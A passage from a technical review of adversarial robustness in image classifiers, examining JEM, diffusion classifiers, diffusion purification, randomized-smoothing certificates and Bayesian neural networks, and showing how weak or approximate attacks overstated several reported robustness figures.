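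One proposed defence for JEM is to run a few of its sampling steps on the test image before classifying it, to move an attacked image back to a more probable one nearby. JEM was tested with 0, 1 and 10 steps against PGD, boundary and Pointwise attacks on 300 images. The PGD attack followed gradients through the sampling and averaged over five runs. JEM was more robust than a standard network even with no sampling steps, and more steps helped further.

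*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, then tested the same three versions on the whole test set:

| Sampling steps | Unaltered images | 4/255, original | 4/255, AutoAttack | 8/255, original | 8/255, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.8% | 50.8% | 42.6% | 19.8% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 92.3% | 67.1% | 45.5% | 41.8% | 8.2% |
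| 10 | 91.0% | 72.6% | 48.0% | 47.6% | 9.9% |

At 8/255, the usual limit, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. JEM is therefore not competitive at that limit, though it keeps some robustness at 4/255. The benefit of ten sampling steps at 8/255 shrank from 28 percentage points to less than 4. Most of the original benefit seems to have come from making the attack harder to run, rather than from moving images back to their true class.

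Grathwohl and colleagues argued that vanishing gradients did not explain their results, because PGD succeeded more often than the gradient-free attacks. That was correct, but their PGD attack was still weak. AutoAttack's gradient-free part alone left the ten-step version of their classifier with 79.3% accuracy, while its better version of PGD left it with 11.7%. The deep Bayes evaluation had the same weakness.

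### Is the sampling a mild form of adversarial training?

Grathwohl and colleagues noted that JEM training resembles adversarial training. Both alter an image by gradient steps to raise some output of the network, then change the weights to lower that output. JEM's sampling raises a different output, and starts from noise or an earlier sample instead of a labelled photograph. *JEM++* (2021), a faster and more stable version of JEM, describes both methods as solving a similar minimax problem. Under PGD, JEM++ was about as robust as JEM, which made it more robust than standard classifiers but less robust than adversarially trained ones.

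*Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) tests this more directly. More sampling steps in training produced samples closer to real images and improved accuracy on unaltered images, but significantly reduced robustness. If the robustness came from a better model of the data, it should have increased. The paper explains that training raises the energy wherever the samples are. Samples some distance from the real images make the energy around those images smooth, while samples very close to them make it sharp. This fits the second explanation better, although the tests used PGD attacks, which had overestimated the robustness of the original JEM.

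In the original tests, the same JEM model resisted both L2 and L-infinity attacks, whereas adversarial training protects mainly against the distance used in training. This result is consistent with the first explanation, but the training procedure could also account for it, because JEM's sampling steps have no size limit in any distance. Removing the gradient steps would better separate the explanations. Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No MCMC for me*, replaced the sampling with a trained generator and matched JEM's original performance. If that version were equally robust under AutoAttack, gradient-based sampling could not be the cause.

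Adversarial training can also give a classifier generative ability. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) interprets adversarially trained networks as energy-based models to explain why people can generate recognisable images from them. Its method, JEAT, matched the gradients of the data distribution better than JEM did. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) added attacked images to the training of JEM++. So when a model is both robust and good at generating images, the generative ability may not be the cause of the robustness, because training on altered images may have produced both.

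Recent work continues to combine the two. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) treats adversarial examples as low-density inputs that should be given high energy in training. Under the off-manifold conjecture, a good density model would do this without training on any attacks. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studies how the balance between JEM's two training terms, log p(y|x) and log p(x), affects a model's alignment with people. Resistance to attack is a separate question, but the same approach would suit it because both terms shape a single network.

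### Generative classifiers trained on attacks

If the training procedure is what matters, a generative classifier trained directly on attacks should be robust. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained one detector h_k for each class k. The detector should output 1 for real images of its class and 0 for everything else, including images altered to look like its class. Its training minimises the sum of two averages:

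- over images outside class k: max over permitted δ of L(h_k(x + δ), 0)
- over images in class k: L(h_k(x), 1)

The method is asymmetrical because it attacks only the images from outside the class. These altered images serve the same purpose as JEM's samples, and the detector learns to tell them from real ones. Yin and colleagues therefore treated the detector's raw output as log p(x, k) plus an unknown constant. The classifier chooses the class with the highest output and can reject an image if even that output is low.

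On MNIST, the error rate of the network of Mądry and colleagues rose from 8% to 94% when the L-infinity limit increased from 0.3 to 0.4. The generative classifier still resisted attack at 0.4, although both were trained with a limit of 0.3. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, the two had similar error rates.

At each step, their attack on the generative classifier raised the output of whichever wrong class scored highest. Tramèr and colleagues, who included this defence among the thirteen they attacked, targeted each wrong class separately and kept the image with the highest output. This takes nine runs with ten classes, but the attack does not fail by pursuing one class when another would have worked. In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) accepted the criticism and noted that the earlier classifier performed much worse than the softmax network it was compared with, despite being ten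 times larger.

His new version used smaller detectors, so that the total size was similar to that of an adversarially trained softmax network, and he tested it with the attack of Tramèr and colleagues. He also dropped the assumption that the unknown constant is the same for every class and learned a correction for each. The corrections turned out to be tiny and changed accuracy on unaltered images only from 88.12% to 88.15%. These are the CIFAR-10 results without the corrections, at an L2 limit of 0.5:

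| | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generative classifier | 88.12% | 72.27% |
| Softmax network | 90.83% | 70.17% |

At the same limit, the score-based classifier had 0% accuracy. Training on attacks thus accounts for a difference of about 70 percentage points, and the choice between a generative and a softmax classifier for about two. The two-point difference is uncertain because the classifiers faced different attacks and because Yin used the test set to decide when to stop training, which makes the generative classifier's figures somewhat optimistic.

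The generative classifier's lead grew as the changes got larger, even though it was trained on attacks limited to 0.3 and the softmax network on attacks limited to 0.5. Yin suggested that modelling each class leads to more meaningful features, and images generated from his classifier resembled the training data more closely. This is the best evidence in this section that a generative model adds something to adversarial training. But the generative classifier consisted of ten separate networks, each trained for 2,000 passes through the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modelling p(x|y). The number of networks also grows with the number of classes, which makes the method hard to use on a dataset such as ImageNet.

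## Diffusion and autoregressive models used as classifiers

The score-based classifier had no measurable robustness on CIFAR-10. Diffusion classifiers use much the same kind of network, yet they have some of the best published results of any generative classifier, including 75.67% robust accuracy at the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. The score-based classifier scores an image by following one smooth path from the image to noise, while a diffusion classifier adds random noise to the image many times and averages the results.

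### Classifying an image by predicting noise

The diffusion model that Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used as a classifier needs no further training. It receives a noisy image, the noise level and a label, and predicts the noise. Classification takes four steps:

1. Draw a noise level t and random noise ε, and add the noise to the test image: x_t = x + σ_t ε.
2. Have the model predict ε from x_t, once for each possible label.
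3. Measure the squared error of each prediction.
4. Repeat with other noise levels and other noise, average the errors for each label, and choose the label with the smallest average.

As a formula, the predicted label is

argmin over y of E_{t,ε} [ w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² ]

where ε_θ is the model's prediction and w_t is the weight of noise level t. The right label tells the model something about the picture under the noise, so it should make the prediction slightly better. With suitable weights, the average error is also the negative ELBO for log p(x|y), apart from a constant. Choosing the smallest error is then Bayes' rule for equally common classes, with the ELBO standing in for the likelihood.

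The weights determine which features count. At low noise the model has to restore fine texture, while at high noise it has only the rough layout of the picture to work from. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) write the bound in terms of the error in the predicted clean image, with weight (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ³_{t+1}. Since that error is σ_t² times the error in the predicted noise, the weight on the noise error is about (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ_{t+1}, so each doubling of the noise level counts equally. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues instead gave every step of the model's noise schedule the same weight. Other weights no longer give a bound on the likelihood, but they can improve classification, as hand-chosen weights did for Imagen.

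### The robust diffusion classifier

The robust diffusion classifier (RDC) builds on this method. Its designers began with an ideal case, a diffusion model that fits a finite training set perfectly. Given a noisy image x_t and a class y, the best possible guess at the clean image is a weighted average of that class's training images x⁽ⁱ⁾:

h*(x_t, y) = Σᵢ sᵢ x⁽ⁱ⁾, with sᵢ proportional to exp( −‖x_t − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² / 2σ_t² )

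The error for class y is the distance from the test image to this average. At low noise nearly all the weight falls on the closest training image, and at high noise the average approaches the mean of the whole class. The ideal diffusion classifier therefore resembles a nearest-neighbour rule, as ABS does, and a small change to the image can alter the distances only slightly. RDC's designers took this as a reason to expect robustness.

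An ideal diffusion model, which fits the training set perfectly, can generate only training images. It classifies by pixel distance to those images, which is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. The kernel density estimator tested by Golan and colleagues works in a similar way, and it came last of seven models on CIFAR-10. Real diffusion models classify photographs well because they depart from this ideal, so they may not share its robustness.

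RDC adds a step before classification, called likelihood maximisation. It moves the test image a short distance to reduce the model's average noise-prediction error, this time without a label:

minimise over x̂ near x: E_{t,ε} [ w_t ‖ε_θ(x̂_t, t) − ε‖² ]

RDC then classifies x̂ instead of x, based on the off-manifold conjecture. If an attack has pushed the image into an improbable region, moving it back to a more probable one should undo the attack. JEM's sampling steps had the same purpose, but most of their apparent benefit at 8/255 disappeared under AutoAttack.

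RDC's other addition is a multi-head network, which reduces computation by predicting the noise for all classes in a single run. A plain diffusion classifier runs the network once per class at each noise level, so with ten classes and 100 noise levels it needs 1,000 runs, while RDC needs 100.

RDC's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 75.67%, up from 73.24% in an earlier version. The newer figure was 4.77 percentage points above the best adversarially trained model of the time, which puts that model at 70.90%. RDC was not trained on any attacks.

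That lead has since nearly disappeared. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench has 75.28%, 0.39 points less, and it runs once per image. Diffusion models have helped adversarial training catch up. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the competitive models on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training. The paper trains such classifiers on extra images from a diffusion model and also aligns their internal features with the diffusion model's. Each change improves robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and neither slows the finished classifier.

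### Purification is a different defence

Diffusion purification also uses a diffusion model, but only to clean the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The best-known version, DiffPure, adds a moderate amount of noise to the image, enough to mask a small adversarial change but not the main content. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step.

The RDC paper also reports an attack on DiffPure that reduced its robust accuracy from the previously reported 71.29% to 44.53%. Later attacks reduced it further. Two problems in testing had greatly inflated the original figure, and both matter for RDC too.

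One problem was that attackers used inaccurate gradients. Purification runs a network dozens of times in a row, and storing everything needed for backpropagation takes too much memory, so attackers approximated the gradient or recomputed parts of it along the way. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in every earlier implementation that used recomputation. In one case, rounding made the network run at slightly different noise levels in the forward and backward directions. With corrected gradients and only ten attack steps, they lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in the best earlier result under the same rules.

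The other problem was that purification is random, so the same attacked image can be misclassified on one run and classified correctly on the next. Most earlier tests purified each final image only once, but an attacker who can resubmit an image needs only one misclassification. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with the example of logging in to an account. When Kassis and colleagues counted an image as safe only if it survived ten purifications, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 17.19%. Taking a majority vote over the ten runs raised it to 39.45%.

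The largest drop was for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. That guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to compute the gradient of a gradient. Standard software omits this term by default, and the original evaluation did not include it. When Kassis and colleagues included it, MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy fell from 92.67% to 25.78% by majority vote, and to 2.73% when any failure among 128 purifications counted as a failure.

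They also offer a theorem to explain why purification fails. The diffusion model's behaviour depends on its input, so an attack that follows the full gradient steers the diffusion model itself towards images that the classifier gets wrong. This undermines the idea that purification is a fixed projection onto the data manifold. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, which is close to a restatement of the chain rule and does not show how large a change an attacker needs.

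Researchers disagree about how best to attack a random purifier. Wang and colleagues argue that different purifications of an image have different weaknesses, so their gradients partly cancel when an attacker averages them. Their attack, DiffHammer, finds the purifications that share a weakness and targets those. Kassis and colleagues reimplemented it with corrected gradients and found no clear advantage over the standard attack. On DiffPure, the two attacks' results differed by three images out of 256. On another purifier, GDMP, DiffHammer reduced majority-vote accuracy to 25.39%, while the standard attack reduced it to 16.8%.

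Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet, even with a majority vote, by altering images smoothly over many neighbouring pixels. Noise does not remove these smooth changes as easily as it removes speckles. The researchers limited the change with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, instead of limiting the change to each pixel, so these figures are not comparable with results at 8/255.

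*TARO* (2026) describes a purifier that held up much better than DiffPure against these smooth changes, which reduced a recent version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy. The new purifier also resisted images made against that version of DiffPure, but its own designers ran the tests. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) saves the attacked images and classifies them again in a separate run, so that a single chance misclassification does not count as a successful attack. In this test, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 61.57% on images from DiffAttack, an earlier attack designed for purification.

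Adding purification to an adversarially trained network does not reliably make it more robust. Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network that had 60.0% robust accuracy by itself. The combination averaged 51.75% under the strongest attack they tried.

### Does the 75.67% still stand?

RDC's likelihood maximisation takes gradient steps on the image, so an attacker who wants the full gradient has to differentiate through those steps, as with MimicDiffusion. The default attack on RDC avoided this by using Athalye and colleagues' backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the likelihood maximisation normally when classifying the image, but computes the gradient as if the image had been left unchanged. This takes less computation, but the resulting gradient can be a poor approximation.

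Wang and colleagues tested how poor it is. They took likelihood maximisation out of RDC, put it in front of an ordinary classifier and attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. They ran the defence ten times on each image:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Images correct in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| BPDA | 55.3% | 27.5% |
| AutoAttack | 32.6% | 18.0% |
| PGD with the full gradient | 18.0% | 9.4% |
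| DiffHammer | 16.2% | 8.0% |

The defence's accuracy fell by 37 percentage points when the attack used the full gradient instead of BPDA. About two-thirds of the accuracy measured under BPDA was therefore due to the approximation. But BPDA can also be the stronger attack. On ten easy ImageNet classes, at a perturbation limit of 4/255, accuracy was 28% under BPDA and 55% under full-gradient PGD, so a tester has to try both.

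This does not establish how robust RDC is, because the complete classifier follows likelihood maximisation with a diffusion classifier instead of an ordinary network. The diffusion classifier may itself be somewhat robust, in which case the complete system would lose less than the table suggests. No published study seems to have tested the complete RDC with full gradients and repeated runs. The 75.67% therefore has not been refuted, but it is only an upper bound, and probably a loose one. It does not justify ranking RDC above an adversarially trained network with 75.28%, whose evaluation involves no random noise and no optimisation inside the classifier.

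A convincing test would attack likelihood maximisation and the class comparison together, using second derivatives, and average over enough noise to get a stable gradient. Each of these requirements slows down an attack on a classifier that is already slow. These defences need so much compute that even running them on a full test set is difficult, which may explain why there are few outside tests.

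The same caution applies to a classifier built from the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) fine-tuned the classifier with the true labels of the training images and reported state-of-the-art accuracy on CIFAR-10 under strong white-box attacks and AutoAttack. The untuned version also did well. However, the classifier estimates its scores using random noise, and AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks is not designed for such estimates.

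### A proof from averaging over noise

A proof would avoid the argument over attacks. Chen, Dong and colleagues start from the diffusion classifier's score for a class, which depends on the squared distance between the predicted clean image h and the actual image x. Multiplying out the square gives three terms:

E‖h(x_t, y)‖² + ‖x‖² − 2 E[h(x_t, y)]·x

The middle term is the same for every class, so it cancels. The other terms contain averages of the network's output over Gaussian noise, which change slowly with x even if the output itself changes sharply. Moving x by a small amount δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy images by δ. If δ is much smaller than the noise, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the network's average output over each is nearly the same.

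A function has a Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance δ can change its output by at most L·δ. For the probability that a diffusion classifier gives to any class, the theorem puts this constant at no more than

L = (1/2√2) · ( √(2/π) + 2/√D ) · Σ_t w_t/(σ_t T)

where D is the number of pixel values and T the number of noise levels. Low noise levels contribute most, because each weight is divided by σ_t. The size of the image hardly matters. On CIFAR-10, 2/√D is 0.04 and √(2/π) is 0.80.

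If the classifier gives probability p_A to the true class and p_B to the runner-up, an attacker can lower p_A and raise p_B by at most L per unit of perturbation. The certified radius is therefore (p_A − p_B)/(2L), by the same reasoning as in the ABS certificate. When the classifier is completely certain (p_A = 1 and p_B = 0), the radius is 0.39 in L2 distance. Chen, Dong and colleagues obtained an average radius of 0.156.

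The small constant L comes from dividing each class's score by D, which keeps the scores in a fixed range regardless of image size. The division doesn't change the predicted label, but it brings the class probabilities closer together and so reduces p_A − p_B. Robustness depends on that gap relative to L, so a small L alone guarantees very little.

### Noised diffusion classifiers

Chen, Dong and colleagues obtained larger radii with randomized smoothing, a standard method that works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the winning label gets at least a share p_A of the votes and no other label gets more than p_B, the certified radius is

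R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

For example, with σ at 0.5 and shares of 99% and 1%, the radius is 1.16. With 90% and 10% it is 0.64.

The method needs a classifier that works on noisy images, but the ordinary diffusion classifier expects a clean one. Noised diffusion classifiers instead estimate how likely the noisy image itself is under each class. The exact version adds more noise to the noisy test image, x_τ, and considers an intermediate image with slightly less noise than the result. The classifier can calculate the mean of this intermediate image exactly from x_τ and the noisier image, but the diffusion model has to estimate it from the noisier image and the label alone. The score for a label is the sum of the squared differences between the calculated and estimated means over all noise levels above τ.

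An approximate version did better. It first removes the noise from x_τ without using a label. For each label, it then adds more noise to x_τ, uses the label to predict a clean image from the result, and compares that image with the first. This is mathematically equivalent to averaging many copies of the exact version, but takes no more computation. Like purification, the method begins by removing noise, but it doesn't use an ordinary classifier.

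On CIFAR-10, using one existing diffusion model and no extra data, Chen, Dong and colleagues certified more images than the best earlier method, which cleaned noisy copies with a diffusion model and passed them to an ordinary classifier:

| L2 radius | Noised diffusion classifier | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.2% | 87.6% |
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 64.6% |
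| 0.75 | 54.5% | 50.4% |

This is the most reliable result for any generative classifier of photographs, because no future attack within these radii can lower the figures, apart from a small allowance for error in estimating the vote shares from samples. At the same L2 limit of 0.5, the score-based classifier had 0% accuracy. Yin's adversarially trained softmax network had 70.17% accuracy under attack, but without a guarantee against future attacks.

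The table also suggests that most of the robustness comes from averaging over noise with a good denoiser. The earlier method did this with an ordinary discriminative classifier and still certified 64.6% at 0.5. Comparing p(x|y) between classes adds about six percentage points. The score-based classifier's failure fits this explanation, since that classifier modelled the images well but did not average over noise.

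The guarantee does not support RDC's 75.67%, because it covers a different classifier and a much smaller change. If every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the change has an L2 length of 1.74. A guarantee with an L2 radius of 0.5 covers all L-infinity changes only up to about 2.3/255. Kassis and colleagues add that certificates of this kind need thousands of noisy copies per image and do not cover larger changes that people still cannot see.

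### The cost of comparing every class

Diffusion classifiers are extremely slow because they run the network once for every combination of class and noise sample. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues reduced the work by trying 25 noise samples for every class and then 250 for the five best classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this still takes about 26,000 runs per image. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* concludes that its own version is also too slow to be a practical classifier.

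Chen, Dong and colleagues used the same noisy images for all classes, which reduced the number of samples they needed, and searched for likely classes before scoring them fully. They report that these changes cut the computation for classification by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, with no loss of certified robustness.

Autoregressive models need even less computation, because they compute a likelihood in one run per class instead of estimating it from many noise samples. Chen, Inouye and Gao turned a visual autoregressive (VAR) model into a classifier. The model's tokens form a series of maps, from a tiny one with the overall layout to a full-sized one with the details. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of these maps, each given the label and the coarser maps before it.

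The coarse maps are often enough to rule out most classes. The first five contain only 55 of the 680 tokens, but they can already tell a fish from a hen. The classifier therefore works in three rounds:

1. It scores all classes on the first six maps and keeps the ten best.
2. It scores those ten on all the maps and keeps three.
3. It scores the last three again on slightly noisy copies of the image's features and adds up the likelihoods.

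They compared it with other classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes. The cost is in billions of arithmetic operations per image. The last two columns give accuracy on sketches of the same kinds of object and on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that people collected because they fool standard networks:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Cost | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 4.1 | 45.5% | 2.0% |
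| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 94.2% | 16.9 | 52.0% | 21.7% |
| Diffusion, two rounds | 90.3% | 415,056 | 53.7% | 16.2% |
| VAR, basic | 83.3% | 14,105 | 36.0% | 10.3% |
| VAR, improved | 89.3% | 4,649 | 34.0% | 10.0% |

The improved VAR classifier uses 1/89 of the compute of the diffusion classifier and is about one percentage point less accurate. It still uses over 1,100 times as much compute as ResNet-50, which is more accurate than either. Generating images faster does not necessarily make a model faster at classification. MeanFlow can generate an image in one step, but it reached only 50.3% accuracy when it used 25 noise samples per class, compared with 86.3% for the diffusion model.

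The diffusion classifier did well on sketches and the VAR classifier did badly, although both are generative. Chen, Inouye and Gao infer that the diffusion classifier's advantage comes from learning to remove noise, not from modelling p(x|y). The certified results for smoothing also support this inference.

The main experiments did not include adversarial attacks, and a careless attack on a VAR classifier would give misleading results. Converting an image into discrete tokens is a form of rounding, so the ordinary gradient through this step is zero or undefined. PGD could fail for that reason alone, which would be gradient masking. Barely visible noise changed 69% of the tokens, which suggests that an attacker who got past the rounding could change the classifier's input substantially with small perturbations.

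### Avoiding shortcuts is not resisting attacks

The best evidence for generative classifiers outside adversarial settings concerns shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the label in the training data but not everywhere else. In a set of celebrity photographs, for example, very few blond people are men, so a network trained to recognise blond hair also learns to use gender. Once such a feature lets a discriminative classifier fit most of the training images with confidence, its loss on them is close to zero, and further training on them teaches it little. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so learning the hair still reduces its loss.

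Li, Kumar and Pathak chose four discriminative methods for their comparison, three of them designed to counter shortcuts. They trained every model from scratch and chose settings without looking at the shifted data. Depending on the dataset, these are accuracies on the worst-served group, on data from a new source, or on both:

| Dataset | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
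| Waterbirds (birds) | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides, new hospital) | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | 58.1% | 61.4% |

On some datasets the generative classifiers also had effective robustness, meaning they did better on the shifted data than expected from their ordinary accuracy. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues had found the same for a diffusion classifier on ImageNet. Large text-to-image models are also hard to mislead by giving one kind of object the surface texture of another.

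None of these tests includes an attacker. Images from a new hospital differ for reasons unrelated to the classifier, whereas an attacker searches for the small change that the classifier handles worst. Li, Kumar and Pathak cite earlier work in which resistance to attack did not carry over to natural shifts, and there is no reason to assume that resistance to natural shifts carries over to attacks.

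The two kinds of robustness may conflict. In a simplified setting with Gaussian data, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that generative classifiers rely more on features that vary little within a class. This helps when those features are reliable and the shortcut is noisy. But in the asymmetric case of Richardson and Weiss, a tiny change to a feature that varies very little in one class is enough to flip the label.

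## The argument that averaging over a Bayesian posterior cancels attack gradients

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) does not model images, so the case for its robustness has to rest on something other than p(x|y). The main theoretical argument concerns the gradient that most white-box attacks follow. Each network in the posterior has a gradient that an attacker could use, but these gradients may point in different directions and cancel in the average. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, stated this as a theorem. Under idealised conditions,

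E_θ [ ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) ] = 0

for almost every point x on the data manifold, where the average runs over weights θ from the posterior. They concluded that every gradient-based attack on such a BNN would fail. Unlike Gal and Smith's conditions, the theorem does not require the network to be invariant to every change that preserves the label.

### The premises

The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The data lie on a manifold that is smooth almost everywhere.
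2. The network is overparameterised. The number of hidden units grows without limit, so some setting of the weights can produce any function that the proof needs.
3. The training data are unlimited and training has run to completion. Earlier theorems about very wide networks show that gradient descent then reaches zero loss on the whole manifold, not just at the training points.
4. The prior is uninformative, so it does not favour one network over another that fits the data equally well. Carbone and colleagues accept a uniform distribution over the weights or a very wide Gaussian.
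5. The average runs over the exact posterior.

The third assumption, zero loss on the whole manifold, is much stronger than high test accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues' network for concentric spheres made no test errors but still had adversarial examples on the spheres. The assumption rules out such examples, so the proof only needs to cover attacks that leave the manifold.

### Along the manifold and across it

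The proof splits the gradient at x into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The loss is zero at x and at all neighbouring points on the manifold, so the part along the manifold is zero.

If the data filled every direction around x, the loss would be zero throughout a ball around x, and no attack within that ball could succeed. In this limit, a network can therefore be vulnerable only where the manifold has fewer dimensions than the image space. Even on such a manifold, it can be robust at many points.

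The second part of the gradient depends on how the network behaves off the manifold, where there are no data to constrain it. Suppose one network has slope v across the manifold at x. Carbone and colleagues pair it with a second function, made by adding a small smooth bump to the first. The bump is zero on the manifold and outside a small ball around x, and its slope across the manifold at x is −2v. The new function therefore fits the data equally well but has slope −v. An overparameterised network can represent this function with some choice of weights.

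Both networks assign the same probability to the training labels and have the same density under an uninformative prior. They therefore have the same posterior density, so their slopes cancel in the posterior average.

### A line in the plane

A small example shows the idea. Suppose that all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane. Let u be the position along the axis and v the height above it. Inputs with positive u belong to class A and the rest to class B. Each model in the posterior computes the score

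f(u, v) = u + b·v

and answers "A" if the score is positive. Since v is zero for every data point, all the models agree on the data, whatever their value of b. Assume that b is symmetric around zero in the posterior, with a standard deviation of 5.

The point u = 1, v = 0 has a score of 1 under every model. With b = 5, moving it down by just over 0.2 makes the score negative. With b = −5, the same move raises the score to about 2, so the attacker would have to move it up. Almost every model can be attacked across the line, but the average model is f = u, whose slope across the line is zero, so only a move along the line can change the label it assigns. That move has to cover a distance of 1, which also changes the true class.

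The example uses the slope of the score instead of the slope of the loss because the loss gradient can be zero without any averaging. The squared loss (f − y)² has gradient 2(f − y)∇f, which is zero wherever f = y. The gradient of cross-entropy is also zero if a smooth network gives the true label a probability of exactly 1, its maximum. A single network with zero loss therefore has a zero loss gradient, but may still have adversarial examples a short step away. Taken literally, the theorem gives a BNN no advantage over a perfectly trained ordinary network.

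One of the paper's NeurIPS 2020 reviewers sketched a simpler proof that relies on this fact. As the data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around the best weights, so the average loss approaches the loss of one network, whose gradient vanishes because the prediction matches the label. The sketch assumes a model of fixed size that could have generated the data, an assumption Carbone and colleagues do not make. The more interesting claim is about the slope of the output, which differs between networks even when they all fit perfectly.

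### What Gaussian processes add

The bump argument shows that every network has a partner with the opposite slope, but not that the posterior gives the two slopes equal weight. If 90% of the posterior had slope +1 and 10% had slope −1, every network would have a partner, but the average slope would be 0.8. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the proof had not established a zero average. A longer paper by the same group, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), describes the earlier cancellation as a conjecture and proves a version of it.

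Their proof uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel K(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. The output of a wide BNN with independent zero-mean Gaussian weights is a sum of many small random contributions, so it becomes Gaussian as the width grows, and the network becomes a Gaussian process with a known kernel.

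For regression, the average prediction after training has an exact formula:

mean f(x) = K(x, X) ( K(X, X) + σ²I )⁻¹ Y

Here X and Y are the training inputs and targets, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the targets. Only the first factor depends on x. Suppose the data lie in a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, and let n be a direction perpendicular to it. For a kernel of the form g(x·x′), the kernel's slope in direction n is g′(x·x′) times n·x′. Since each training input x′ is in the subspace, n·x′ is zero, so the average slope in direction n is zero too.

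The kernel of a fully connected network also depends on the squared lengths of x and x′, but this adds only a term proportional to n·x to the slope, and n·x is zero. Bortolussi and colleagues extend the result to classification. They also state it for kernels based on a sum of powers of the differences between x and x′, but their argument works only for squares, because the difference between two points in the subspace is at right angles to n, but the vector of its cubed components, which appears in the slope for fourth powers, usually isn't.

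Under the prior, the slope perpendicular to the subspace is uncorrelated with the function's value at every point in the subspace. In a Gaussian process, uncorrelated quantities are independent, so the training labels carry no information about that slope. Training therefore leaves its distribution unchanged, with a mean of zero and the original spread.

This explains why the new theorem holds for a training set of any size, whereas the 2020 version needed unlimited data. It also explains why individual networks remain vulnerable, since the variance of the slope does not vanish. With limited data, a gradient along the subspace may remain, and it shrinks only as the BNN learns to fit the whole subspace.

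The cancellation argument assumes that the data lie in a flat subspace, which real images do not. Bortolussi and colleagues argue, without proving a bound, that the cancellation should hold approximately on a curved manifold, because with many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a small patch of a smooth manifold is nearly flat. This is plausible for kernels that decay with distance, but a kernel based on dot products need not decay.

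### The experiments offered in support

Carbone and colleagues first tested the theorem on "half moons", two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. They trained BNNs with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), using 32 to 512 hidden units per layer and 5,000 to 15,000 training points. The average gradient shrank as they added hidden units or training points.

The experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST used HMC and variational inference. Single networks from the posterior had gradients far from zero, but the average gradient over about 100 networks was close to zero. This average fell faster with HMC than with variational inference.

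This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average of random vectors is usually shorter than the vectors themselves, even if their true mean is not zero. Suppose that a gradient component has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across the posterior. Its typical size falls from 1.0 for one network to 0.14 for an average of 100. An attacker with enough draws could still find the component's sign, which is all that FGSM needs. Carbone and colleagues recognised this problem and compared FGSM and PGD with a random attack, which changed every pixel by +0.1 or −0.1.

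In three of the four combinations of dataset and inference method, the random attack reduced accuracy more than either gradient attack. For the variational BNN on Fashion-MNIST, it reduced accuracy to 74.4%, compared with 83.4% for FGSM and 91.6% for PGD. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients were uninformative. But the random attack succeeded on at least 17% of the images where PGD had failed, so PGD had missed adversarial examples that existed. FGSM, which takes one step, also did more damage than PGD, which takes many. Athalye and colleagues had listed both patterns as signs of gradient masking two years earlier. Feng and colleagues later overturned the robust accuracies reported for MNIST.

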